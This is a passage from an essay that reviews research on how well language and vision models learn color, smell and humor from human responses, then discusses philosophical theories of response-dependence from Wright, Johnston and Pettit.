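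GPT-4 grouped the same hex codes differently when the prompts were in Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*sinij*) and lighter blue (*goluboj*), and GPT-4 used both, though it divided the blues somewhat differently than Russian speakers do. Its usual name was *sinij* for 18 chips and *goluboj* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. So the model had learned something about how different groups of people name colors, which it could not have learned from a single table of coordinates.

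### Matching colors without labels

Correlation can be high even when the match is poor. A model that distinguishes reds from blues but confuses individual reds still gets most comparisons right. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used a harder test. They removed the labels and tried to recover them from the pattern of similarities alone.

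Suppose people rate the difference between red and orange at 0.2, between red and blue at 0.7, and between orange and blue at 0.9. A model has rated the differences between three colors whose names we have hidden: 0.25 between A and B, 0.65 between B and C, and 0.95 between A and C. If we guess that A is orange, B is red and C is blue, each of the model's ratings differs from the human one by 0.05, and the squared errors add up to 0.0075. If we swap red and orange, they add up to 0.1275. The first guess therefore fits better, and we found it from the ratings alone.

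The general method minimizes the same kind of error over all possible matchings:

min over Γ of Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is how dissimilar people judge colors i and j to be, and D′_kl is the dissimilarity between colors k and l in the model. Γ_ik is the weight on pairing person-color i with model-color k in a matching. A pairing is correct if the model-color with the most weight for person-color i is the same color, and the matching rate is the percentage of correct pairings.

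Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colors, and 426 people with normal color vision had rated pairs of them. The models again received hex codes. A random matching would get about one color right.

| Compared with people who have normal color vision | Rank correlation | Colors matched (of 93) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| Red, green and blue screen values | 0.60 | 5 |

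CIELAB correlates with people's ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet it recovers only 4 colors. A perfectly regular color wheel would match itself equally well after any rotation, so the method depends on irregularities, such as a region where neighboring colors seem unusually distinct. GPT-4 reproduced enough of these for the method to work. It can't have done this just by computing the distance between the codes, since the method failed with both color spaces.

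The same study included 257 people with red-green color deficiency. GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.67, but the matching recovered only 1 of the 93 colors. GPT-4 had learned the responses of one group of subjects (S in the response schema), the majority. We don't know whether it would have done better if the prompt had asked it to answer as a color-blind person.

These tests are less purely verbal than they seem. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) point out that hex codes appear in the code of web pages, close to text about what the page shows. The training data of a model trained on such pages therefore includes many records of colors that designers chose by eye. For example, even if the data conthave no images of strawberries, they probably include pages about strawberries that specify a red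 background.

### What people learn about color without seeing it

People blind since birth also learn about color from language. Locke doubted that they could learn much. He told of a blind man who, after long study, announced that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

Judy Kim and colleagues tested this kind of doubt in 2021 by questioning blind and sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely than the sighted ones to say bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but they reasoned about color in much the same way. Both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a color than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colors they do. The blind participants evidently understood that a fruit's color comes from the kind of fruit it is, that a stop sign's color has a purpose,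 and that a car's color is mostly a matter of taste.

Language seems to convey how color works better than it conveys which things have which colors. Sighted people rarely tell each other that bananas are yellow. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so it can learn facts that are seldom stated. GPT-4's success with the 93 colors is partly due to that volume. Neither the model nor a person blind from birth can use this knowledge to pick out a red shirt unless a person or instrument first gives them information about the shirt.

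### Associations and metaphors

GPT-4 matches people's associations between concepts and colors, such as anger and red, much better for some concepts than for others. Text might be expected to work best for such associations, because nobody can check them by looking. Mukherjee and colleagues asked 720 people how strongly they associated 70 concepts, ranging from carrots and lions to justice, love and evil, with 71 colors. GPT-4 rated the same combinations from hex codes. On average, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67, while those of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.93. GPT-4's correlations for individual concepts ranged from 0.08 to 0.93, and tended to be higher when people associated a concept with only a few colors. It came close to human agreement on lions but fell well short on boats, which can be any color.

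*Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue* (Savchuk, 2025) reports experiments by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues on words with no obvious color. More than 500 men with normal color vision and more than 150 color-blind men chose the best color for each word from a list of twelve. Between 20 and 40 percent of each group agreed on a color for any given word, compared with 8 percent by chance. They most often chose blue for "math" and gray for the made-up word "gricker". GPT-3.5 also gave blue for "math", but overwhelmingly gave green for "gricker". When asked which color was least like "math", people most often chose pink, while GPT-3.5 gave purple. The researchers could make little sense of many of the model's other answers to such questions.

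The color-blind men's associations were closer to those of the other men than to the model's. Guilbeault takes this as evidence that even limited experience of color matters for understanding it, but a later model might agree with people much more. GPT-3.5 was a weak model of color even in 2023, when it matched only 11 of Kawakita and colleagues' 93 colors and GPT-4 matched 85. The agreement between the two groups of men also doesn't clearly support his explanation. In Kawakita and colleagues' study, people with color deficiency judged the similarity of colors so differently from people with normal vision that only 7 of the 93 colors could be matched between the groups. If color-blind people see colors so differently but associate them with words in much the same way as others do, the associations may come mostly from a shared culture.

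### From images to colors

A vision-language model combines a network that processes images with a language model that answers questions about them. It is trained largely on pictures paired with text that people wrote. It learns the word "red" from many photographs whose captions mention red buses and red dresses. It has to find what these photographs have in common, but nobody has to tell it which pixels are red.

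The first large tests of such models on color are already dated. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested 32 models on more than 1,400 images. The best overall score on perception and reasoning was 59.6 percent, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when it reasoned step by step. Results varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object that has a given color | 89.6 | 90.1 |
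| Recognize a color | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Compare colors | 71.3 | 79.8 |
| Read a number or letters hidden in colored dots | 66.8 | 94.0 |
| Judge colors in an illusion | 50.5 | 63.0 |
| Count the colors in an image | 43.1 | 62.0 |

The human scores come from only three people, so small gaps mean little. The large gap on hidden numbers is meaningful, because people with normal color vision read them at a glance, while most of the models that anyone can download scored below 30 percent. A lack of knowledge about color blindness does not explain these low scores. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (2025) first asked a set of models what these dot patterns are for and what protanopia, one type of color blindness, is, and all of them answered correctly. Scores also depend on the form of the question. In *IllusionBench+* (2025), the model Qwen-vl-plus got 98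 percent of true-or-false questions about such patterns right but did worse on multiple-choice questions.

Liang and colleagues also recolored photographs and asked questions about them that had nothing to do with color. Recoloring objects doesn't usually stop a person from counting them, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered correctly for the original and all the recolored versions in only 46 percent of cases. That figure rose to 70 percent when the model reasoned step by step.

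Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested naming more closely, using small models and plain patches of color. On 111 chips that people name consistently, the models' names matched people's 83 to 100 percent of the time. On all 330 chips of the standard set, agreement fell to between 64 and 83 percent. For the full set, the names were compared with those from two computer models of human naming rather than with new human answers, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in those two models.

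Each model then named each of 957 colors from the xkcd survey 100 times. The models shared 21 color terms, which made up about two-thirds of their answers, but they differed in how finely they divided colors. One called a wide range of blues "blue", while another also used "light blue" and "dark blue". Qwen2.5 was also less consistent than GLM4.1V. It had only two color names that it gave to at least one color all 100 times, while GLM4.1V had 24. A model that gives the same color different names may still reproduce the spread of names a crowd would use, but an individual speaker is usually more consistent.

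### Changed lighting and illusions

People correct for lighting when they judge color. A machine that only read pixel values would call a white wall orange in the evening. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on problems like this and found an average accuracy of 59 percent for color, compared with 72 percent for recognizing the same shape from a different angle. Across the color, shape and size tests, some small models scored below 20 percent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro exceeded 90 percent. Larger models usually did better, but model size explained only about a tenth of the variation in color scores.

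Newer evidence on lighting concerns gloss and metal, which, like color, have to be distinguished from the effects of the light. In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) showed people and 12 models an object and asked which of two others had the same surface material. When only the lighting differed, the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was correct 80 percent of the time and people 77 percent. When the shape differed instead, people did better, by 83 percent to 74. The images that people found hard also tended to be hard for the better models. These results suggest, but don't prove, that current models could also handle changes of lighting about as well as people when judging color.

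The correct answer to a question about an illusion depends on whether the question is about the physical facts or about how the picture looks. Two identical gray patches can look different because one has a yellow background and the other a blue one. *ColorBench* scores answers by whether the colors really differ, so a model that shared the human response would lose points, as the human participants apparently did. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew new versions of 25 illusions and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both kinds of question. He ran each model with and without extended reasoning.

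Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 percent of the time when asked about physical fact, but the illusory answers returned when the question was about appearance, even if the prompt had just stated the truth. In the color-contrast illusion, whenever Sonnet answered that the patches looked different, it chose the side that people choose, and its answer switched when Watanabe reversed the surroundings. Haiku did the same with extended reasoning but almost always chose the opposite side without it. When Watanabe removed the surroundings, both models answered that the patches looked the same.

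Those controls rule out a preference for one side, and for color contrast they make it unlikely that the models had just recognized a famous picture. Recognition is harder to rule out for other figures. For example, both models reported the triangle in a well-known illusion even after Watanabe had turned its corner pieces so that people would see no triangle. He adds that his data can't show whether the models' processing of the image makes the patches appear different, or whether the models have learned how people describe such pictures.

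Igali and Shamoi looked inside eleven image networks and compared them with COLIBRI's overlapping categories, using the same kind of similarity comparison as before. The closest match, a rank correlation of 0.67, came from masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures and never see captions, so they are never given color names. The best of the other networks reached 0.58. After they statistically removed whatever CIELAB distances could explain, the gap grew, with the best masked autoencoder at 0.47 and the best of the others at 0.28. The networks also differed in other ways, including their training data, so the training method may not fully explain the gap.

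### Has the machine learned color or only people's responses?

Machines reliably learn the color judgments that people make quickly and mostly agree on. The better models can name a typical red, find the green cup in a photograph, and say which of two colors is closer to a third. They are less reliable with in-between shades, and the evidence that they can separate a color from its lighting is encouraging but indirect. Models have only partly matched human color associations. Many of the poor scores belong to models from 2023 to 2025, so some of these gaps may have closed.

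If red is response-dependent, a machine that always gave the answers of normal viewers in good light would never misclassify a red thing, even if it had no experience of red. This is a reply to the possible objection that even a perfect score would show only that a machine had learned what people say about red, not what red is.

A machine that only repeats common descriptions could fail on cases nobody has described, so the most informative tests use new cases. Watanabe's newly drawn illusions are a modest example. A harder test would train a model without any data from one group of viewers, such as people with a particular color deficiency, then give it a description of their cones and ask it to predict which lights they would confuse. A model that passed would have learned how responses to color depend on the viewer, as well as what those responses usually are.

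The machines also had help beyond any human responses they were trained on. Cameras record red, green and blue because people have three types of cone, and common image formats define those three values by reference to the CIE's standard observer. These choices had largely settled which lights count as the same color before training began. This may partly explain how a network trained without captions could come so close to human categories.

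A camera's sensitivities only approximate those of the eye, so two fabrics that people can tell apart may produce identical values in a photograph, and two that look the same to people may produce different ones. In the first case, a machine that has only the photograph cannot recover the difference, however many color names people have taught it.

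## Smell and humor as harder cases

Smell and humor seem to depend on human responses as much as color does, but nobody has built the equivalent of a camera for either. A thing smells fishy if it would smell fishy to people with a normal sense of smell, and a joke is funny if it would amuse the right audience (or, as some philosophers prefer, if it merits their amusement). Premise 3 in the argument from color is that machines can learn color because color is response-dependent. Smell and humor test this premise, because if it is true, machines should learn them about as well as they learn color.

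### Predicting a smell from a molecule

A molecule's smell is hard to predict from its structure. According to *Hierarchies of smell*, adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) does not change the smell of some molecules but makes others odorless. Molecules with unrelated structures can also smell almost the same.

Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a neural network to predict odor words from a molecule's structure. The training data came from two flavor and fragrance databases and covered about 5,000 molecules, each with several labels from a list of 138, such as "creamy" or "grassy".

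The network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. It starts with a short list of numbers for each atom, describing properties such as its element, charge and number of attached hydrogens, and another list for each bond. It then updates each atom's list using the lists of its neighbors. After a few rounds, a carbon atom's list also includes information about its surroundings, such as a sulfur atom two bonds away. The network combines the atoms' lists into 256 numbers for the whole molecule and uses these to calculate a score for each odor label.

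Training adjusts all these steps to make the scores fit the labels, so molecules with similar labels tend to get similar sets of 256 numbers. Those numbers are a molecule's coordinates on the principal odor map. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (2022), distances on the map had a correlation of 0.73 with differences in the molecules' odor labels, compared with −0.12 for a standard way of comparing structures.

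For a stricter test, Lee and colleagues chose 400 new molecules that differed in structure or smell from those in the training data. They taught a panel of at least 15 people to use 55 odor words, with a reference smell for each word. To join, people had to rate common smells twice and get a correlation above 0.35 between their two sets of ratings. Such a low threshold suggests that one person's descriptions vary a lot. The panel's average ratings were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.80 between the first and second rounds.

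Lee and colleagues discarded 77 of the samples, mostly because they smelled too faint or seemed contaminated. For each of the other 323, they calculated how closely the model's 55 predictions followed the panel's average, then did the same for each panelist's ratings. The model came closer than the median panelist for 53 percent of the molecules, compared with 41 percent for an older method trained on the same data.

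The model matched the panel's average about as well as a typical panelist did, which is impressive because the panelists could smell each sample and the model had only the structure. But this doesn't show that the model describes smells better than people do. The panelists were reporting what they smelled, without trying to guess what everyone else would say, and a prediction of the average has an advantage over any one person's report because averaging removes much of the individual variation.

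The model was much better with some words than others. It did best on "garlic" and "fishy", which have clear chemical causes (sulfur compounds and amines), and worst on "musk", which covers at least five classes of structure. Panelists also agreed less about musk than about common food smells. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues chose 41 sets of three molecules, each made up of a reference molecule and two others, in which the one closer to the reference in structure smelled less like it. The model predicted this correctly for half of the sets, which is no better than chance, but the older method did so for only 19 percent.

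Lee and colleagues analyzed 50 of their samples and found that strong-smelling impurities caused the odor in 15. The panel had described one supposedly new odor as buttery, but it came from traces of diacetyl, a chemical well known for its buttery smell. Lee and colleagues estimate that impurities significantly affected 31.5 percent of their samples.

### Concentration and mixtures

Smells don't combine as simply as lights do. *olBlend* (2026) cites experiments in which one component of a mixture suppressed another. Lee and colleagues therefore compare their map to the Munsell system, an orderly arrangement of colors that doesn't predict mixtures, and say that a smell counterpart to the CIE's system is still to come.

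Recent work has focused on this gap. *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks* (2026) starts with a general model of chemistry and trains it on the same kind of odor labels. What the model learns about single molecules also helps it predict how easily people can tell two mixtures apart. *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (2026) describes a method that predicts the odor of each molecule in a mixture and then combines the predictions. On 172 real mixtures, it outperformed the models it was compared with. Progress may not require larger networks, since *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) reports that simpler methods predict how similar two mixtures smell about as well as deep models do.

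The smell of some molecules also changes in character as they become more concentrated, so a fixed label such as "floral" may be right only at some concentrations. *GraphNOSE* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of current models and describes predicting smell from structure as still an open problem.

### Explaining jokes and ranking them

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Editors choose three finalists, and for many contests readers also rated the captions online as unfunny, somewhat funny or funny. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned the contest into three tasks: matching a caption to its cartoon, choosing the better of two captions, and explaining the joke. In 2023 GPT-4 matched 84.5 percent of captions correctly, compared with 94 percent for people. Judges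 preferred a human explanation to GPT-4's more than two-thirds of the time.

Models have since become much better at explaining jokes. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) lists the points that an explanation of each joke must mention. In one cartoon, a man gives a campaign speech in a forest while animals watch, and the caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." A good explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels and that a weasel is also an animal. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5 percent of the required points, though no model exceeded 60 percent on a harder subset. The true figures may be a little lower, because the model that graded the explanations tended to be lenient. Some models whose reasoning was trained only on mathematics, science or programming also improved at explaining jokes, so the skill seems to depend partly on general reasoning.

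Understanding a joke is different from finding it funny. The first study in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques* found that people who understood the jokes less well tended to like them more. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, found a similar gap in language models. OpenAI's o1-preview could explain more than 85 percent of New Yorker cartoon captions well, but giving its explanations to GPT-4o made GPT-4o only about three percentage points better at choosing the funnier caption. Telling GPT-4o to act as a longtime New Yorker reader or the caption contest's editor helped just as little.

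Training on readers' votes helped much more. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons, then tested it on other cartoons. The easier pairs combined a top-ten caption with one ranked around 1,000th, and the harder pairs combined a caption ranked in the 30s with one ranked just below 300th. A choice counted as correct if it matched the readers' ranking.

| | Easier pairs (%) | Harder pairs (%) |
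|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions and examples only | 67.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o, trained on readers' votes | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Five experts, average | 78.0 | 61.6 |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0 | 66.0 |

The experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the trained model's small lead over their average may be due to chance. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), the readers' ranking is also imprecise in places because some captions have only a few dozen ratings.

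In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained a freely available model to look for what is out of place in a cartoon and how a caption makes sense of it, then rewarded it for choosing the captions readers preferred. Its accuracy on Hessel and colleagues' pairs rose from 56 to 76 percent, while o3 scored 63 percent and 21 non-experts scored 66 percent. But on Zhou and colleagues' harder pairs it scored 51 percent, hardly better than guessing.

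Predicting an individual's choice is harder than predicting a crowd's. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied et al., 2026) used records of an online party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five leading models from 2025 chose the same card as the player in 13 to 18 percent of rounds. That was better than guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time, but worse than choosing whichever of the ten cards was most popular overall, which would be right 19 percent of the time. Only one person judged each round, so we can't tell how often a second person would have made the same choice, and much of the models' error may come from differences in taste.

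The models agreed with each other in 21 to 45 percent of rounds, more often than any of them agreed with the players. This was partly because they shared tendencies that had little to do with the particular joke. For example, four of the five chose cards about bodies and bodily functions far more often than people did.

### How much people agree about what is funny

People agree more about whether something is a joke than about how good a joke it is. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) measured agreement about tweets with a statistic called alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.57 for whether a tweet was humorous but only 0.16 for how funny it was. Even among the eleven people who rated the most tweets, alpha for funniness was 0.26.

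Average humor ratings are steadier than individual ones, as with smell. For *We Are Humor Beings* (2015), ten people rated each of 6,400 illustrated scenes. When the researchers split the raters into two groups, the groups' averages agreed more closely as the groups got larger. People also agreed more about scenes that clearly weren't funny than about those that were. This may be why 20 people who rated machine-written captions for *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) agreed fairly well (0.49 on a similar scale), since some of the captioning methods were much weaker than others.

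The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. The three people in Hessel and colleagues' study chose the crowd's preferred caption 84 percent of the time but the editors' preferred caption only 65 percent of the time. Vural and colleagues tested a professional who chose correctly in all of Hessel and colleagues' pairs but agreed with readers on only 60 percent of Zhou and colleagues' easier pairs and 40 percent of the harder ones. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that more people will get. The professional knew the contest well and might also have remembered some of the finalists.

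### Five features that affect learning

The three concepts differ in at least five ways that could affect how easily a machine learns them.

| | Color | Smell | Humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying dimensions | Three, from the three types of cone | Hundreds of receptor types, but perhaps far fewer dimensions of perceived smell | Not researched for this table |
| Agreement among people | High for clear cases: 86 percent gave the same description of the dress under white light | Strong for garlic, weak for musk | Alpha of 0.57 for whether a tweet is humorous, 0.16 for how funny it is |
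| Stability of conditions | Lighting matters, but researchers can measure and control it | Concentration can change an odor, and impurities affected about 31.5 percent of samples in one test | No measurement found |
| Background knowledge | Little for naming a plain patch | Some: panelists needed training, and agreed more on familiar smells | A lot: captions refer to people and characters such as Jane Goodall and Superman |
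| Independent check on errors | A meter and the CIE's table show whether two samples match | Chemical analysis can find impurities, but no reliable instrument measures odor | Experts can list what a joke refers to, but no check on funniness found |

The number of dimensions is the least certain entry for smell. *Understanding the Odour Spaces* (Kumar, Kaur and colleagues, 2015) attributes some of the difficulty of predicting smells to the hundreds of receptors involved. But *Grounding olfactory perception in language* finds that the principal odor map shares much of its structure with a map made by a different method, and suggests that people may extract only a few features from a molecule. If so, smell may be more like color than the number of receptors implies, and the main difficulty may be predicting those features from the molecule.

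A color meter relies on the CIE's table, which came from human responses, so its check is independent only of the person looking at the sample. It can still show that a tired inspector has passed a bad batch of paint. If someone laughs at a weak joke because everyone else in the room is laughing, no meter can detect the mistake. Researchers can only ask more people, preferably ones who can't hear the others laughing.

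Smell and humor also depend on human responses, but machines have not learned them as well as color, so response-dependence can't fully explain the success with color. A defender of premise 3 might reasonably reply that machines predict all three about as well as people agree with one another. The odor model is about as close to the panel's average as a typical panelist is, and the trained GPT-4o ranks captions about as well as a typical expert, although the card game doesn't fit this pattern well. But if machines can learn a concept only as well as people agree about it, knowing that the concept is response-dependent isn't enough to predict how well machines will learn it.

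These three cases can't show which of the five features matters most, because color has the advantage on nearly all of them. The amount of training data also differs greatly, from millions of color names to labels for about 5,000 molecules. But agreement among people is probably not enough to let a model learn a concept. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one language model label texts according to a concept, then asked another to work out the concept from the labels. Models could convey "joke ends with surprise" but not "comic voice", and the trend across models suggested that larger ones would also fail. Yet people agreed moderately or strongly on 76 percent of the concepts that seemed to have this kind of limit. The experiment tested whether models can put a concept into words for each other, so a model trained directly on human ratings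 might do better.

How well a machine can learn values from people's reactions may depend on where values fall on these five features. If judging cruelty is like recognizing garlic, a machine may learn it well from those reactions. If it is like choosing the funniest caption, a machine might need reactions from every group whose values it has to learn, and no instrument could settle cases where those groups disagree.

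## What makes a concept response-dependent

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it, but they disagree about why. Euthyphro thinks the gods' love makes the act pious. Socrates thinks the gods love the act because it is already pious. Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast. It concerns the order of determination, that is, whether responses make a thing F or only detect that it is already F.

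An "if and only if" statement (a biconditional) can't settle this, because both men accept it. The response schema is also a biconditional, so it has the same limitation. A tabletop is square if and only if it would look square to people with good eyesight who examine it properly. A tomato is red if and only if it would look red to them in good light. Even if both statements are true, most people would say that the tabletop looks square because it is square, while it is at least tempting to say that the tomato counts as red because of how it looks. Wright wanted tests to separate the two cases.

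### The chameleon

We might start with this version of the schema, which uses judgments as the response:

x is F if and only if S would judge that x is F if conditions C held.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample to the biconditional that a thing is red if and only if people would judge it red in good light. A red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. Nobody can judge its color without turning on a light, but the light makes it turn green to match the carpet. So the chameleon is red in the dark, although nobody would judge it red in good light. The biconditional is false here, even though the example gives no reason to think that redness is independent of human responses. Mark Johnston called this the problem of "altering", because creating the right conditions for judging the thing changes it.

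Wright's solution is to move the conditions to the front:

If C holds, then x is F if and only if S judges that x is F.

This version applies only once the light is on. By then the chameleon is green and people judge it green, so the two sides agree. But we can't use it alone to determine the color of anything in the dark. To conclude that a tomato in a closed refrigerator is red, we also have to assume that opening the door won't change its color. That assumption is safe for tomatoes but not for chameleons, or for photographic paper, which darkens in the light.

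### Wright's four conditions

Moving C to the front does nothing to settle the order of determination. Wright argues that people's judgments determine what is F, instead of merely tracking it, if the new equation meets four conditions:

1. Anyone who has the concept F can know that the equation is true just by thinking about the concept. Philosophers call such knowledge a priori.
2. The descriptions of S and C are substantial. "Whatever conditions lead to correct judgments" is not, because it would make the equation true of any quality at all.
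3. The descriptions of S and C are independent of the facts in question, so they don't presuppose anything about whether x is F.
4. Nothing explains why the equation meets the first three conditions better than the hypothesis that judgments determine what is F.

Pain shows why Wright needs the fourth condition. Someone who understands the word "pain" is in pain if and only if she judges that she is. We can know this a priori, and it presupposes nothing about whether she is in pain. But the equation holds because people are directly aware of their own pains and so don't make mistakes about them, not because their judgments create the pain.

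According to Wright, red passes all four tests, but moral values are neither primary nor secondary qualities. Anyone who understands "red" knows that red things look red to normal people in good light. The conditions mention daylight, distance and working eyesight, but not the color of the object. They also require the observer to have the concept of red, which may look circular. Wright replies that he isn't trying to define red in other terms, and that having the concept doesn't tell anyone what color a particular object is. David Yates is more doubtful in his survey *Response-Dependence* (2008), because he thinks it likely that nobody can know an equation a priori if the same concept appears on both sides.

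Independence is hard to satisfy for the concept *square*. A square table looks like some other four-sided figure from most of the chairs around it, so an observer has to look from several positions. But then the table must keep its shape while the observer walks around, and this requirement presupposes that the table already has a shape. Wright suggests avoiding the problem by having several people look from different positions at the same moment and going by what most of them report.

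The first condition is a more serious problem. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, and we can check these by measuring. Careful looking usually agrees with careful measurement, but we know this only from experience, and Wright calls it a "deep fact of experience". Sometimes the two disagree. To most people, a square patch of evenly spaced horizontal stripes looks slightly taller than it is wide, even in good light and from any reasonable distance. When we measure the patch and find that it is square, we trust the measurement over how the patch looks.

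We can measure colors, but color meters depend on the CIE's table, which is accurate only if it fits people's color matches. If a meter's reading conflicts with the color matches of a large group of normal observers, we should recalibrate the meter, whereas if a ruler's measurements conflict with the same observers' judgment about whether a shape is square, the observers are wrong. This seems to be the clearest practical difference between the concepts of color and squareness.

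Wright's equation for red applies to every suitable observer, so if two of them disagree about an object in good light, it implies that the object both is and isn't red. This hardly matters for a ripe tomato, but it matters a great deal for unique green, which normal observers place at different wavelengths. We could fix this by accepting the majority's judgment or by applying the equation only to clear cases. Either change seems reasonable, but a person can understand the word "green" without knowing which one to make, so the corrected equation is not obviously a priori.

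### The missing explanation

Johnston coined the term "response-dependence", but he came to think that our ordinary color concepts are not response-dependent in the way many philosophers had supposed. Yates sets out his "missing explanation" argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose we can know a priori that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions, and that this is true in every possible case.
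2. People ordinarily think that a tomato is disposed to look red because it is red.
3. If two statements are equivalent in the strong sense of step 1, we should be able to replace one with the other in a true explanation without getting something that we can see is false just by thinking about it.
4. But if we replace "it is red" in step 2, we get "a tomato is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red." Nothing can explain itself in this way.

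At least one of these steps must be wrong, and Johnston rejects step 1. He thinks step 2 is part of what we mean when we call redness a quality that we see. His conclusion is only about the concept of redness. Scientists could still discover that redness is a disposition to look red, just as they discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have learned by thinking about the concept of water.

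Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit replied in 1993 that the question "why is it disposed to look red?" is ambiguous. It might mean "why does the tomato have this disposition?", which has an answer involving the tomato's pigment. Or it might mean "why does the disposition show itself, so that the tomato looks red?" They argue that people who say a tomato looks red because it is red are answering the second question. Replacing "is red" with "is disposed to look red" in that answer gives "the tomato looks red because it is disposed to look red." This is still informative because it rules out a red lamp as the cause. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is informative in the same way.

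Johnston answered that this explanation is too weak. On his view, seeing a color means being receptive to how things are. The tomato's redness must therefore explain why the tomato is disposed to look red at all, as well as why it looks red on a particular occasion. Macdonald (2015), in *What is Colour?*, finds his case compelling and agrees that we couldn't really see colors if they were response-dependent. Alexander Miller has argued that seeing requires only the weaker explanation.

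Yates leaves this dispute open but raises the further problem that dispositions may not cause anything. If a thing with a certain disposition must look red in the right circumstances, the disposition and the look may be too closely connected to count as cause and effect. It would then be hard to say that we detect redness in the world rather than project it onto the world.

It isn't obvious who is right about the ordinary concept, because most people have probably never had a reason to choose between the two explanations. A machine that is learning color could ignore the dispute for most purposes, since all these philosophers agree that tomatoes look red to normal observers in good light. They disagree about whether the concept of red guarantees this.

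### What color might be instead

The view that colors are dispositions to look a certain way has two main alternatives. Physicalists identify red with a physical property, such as a way of reflecting light, or with a long list of such properties. One objection is that physically very different surfaces can look the same, so physical similarity may not correspond to visible similarity. A shade of blue might be physically more like yellow than like another shade of blue. Primitivists, such as Macdonald, hold that colors are simple properties of surfaces that depend on microscopic structure but are not identical to it. In her view, a red surface is disposed to look red because it is red, which is the explanation Johnston wanted. Critics of primitivism point out that goldfish have color vision much like ours but also see into the near ultraviolet, and ask which simple properties the goldfish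 are seeing. Macdonald replies that there may be more colors than people can see, just as there are sounds that only dogs can hear. The critics also suspect that the microscopic structure causes everything the color is supposed to cause, so the color itself has no effect. Macdonald argues that a color can still affect what people see.

### How people learn the word "red"

Pettit's account is compatible with a physicalist view of redness and keeps the link between being red and looking red. It begins with how people learn the word "red". In *Looks as Powers* (2003), Pettit argues that they start with a property that other people can point to in things, rather than with ideas about red sensations, normal observers or normal conditions.

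Suppose a child learns "red" from a tomato, a fire engine and a ball. She learns that she can find out whether something is red by looking at it or asking someone who has, and that looking usually gives the right answer. One night she sees a car under an orange streetlight and says it is brown. Her father says the same car was red that afternoon. If they assume the car has a real color that most people can usually see, something must explain the difference. They decide the lamp made the car look brown, and she becomes cautious about judging colors under orange lamps.

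Over time a community identifies many obstacles like this, including strange lighting, tinted glasses and color blindness. Normal conditions are those without any such obstacle, or, in a phrase of Pettit's that Yates quotes, those "fit to survive practices of resolving discrepancies." Speakers who follow this practice are committed to calling a thing red if and only if it would look red in the absence of obstacles. They can work out this biconditional by thinking about how they use the word, so it is a priori in Pettit's sense, but they can use the word correctly without having worked it out. As the Internet Encyclopedia notes, Pettit thinks the biconditional belongs to the theorists who describe the practice.

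On this account, human responses settle which property the word "red" refers to, but they don't give the tomato that property. Pettit assumes the property is probably a way of reflecting light, or a group of such ways, and a tomato would reflect light the same way if nobody were there to see it. We notice the property because it makes things look red, but we don't think of it as a power to make things look red. This also gives Johnston something closer to the explanation he wanted, because the way a tomato reflects light explains why it is disposed to look red. The encyclopedia entry *Response-Dependence Theories* recommends this kind of theory to anyone who wants to accept response-dependence without revising common sense much.

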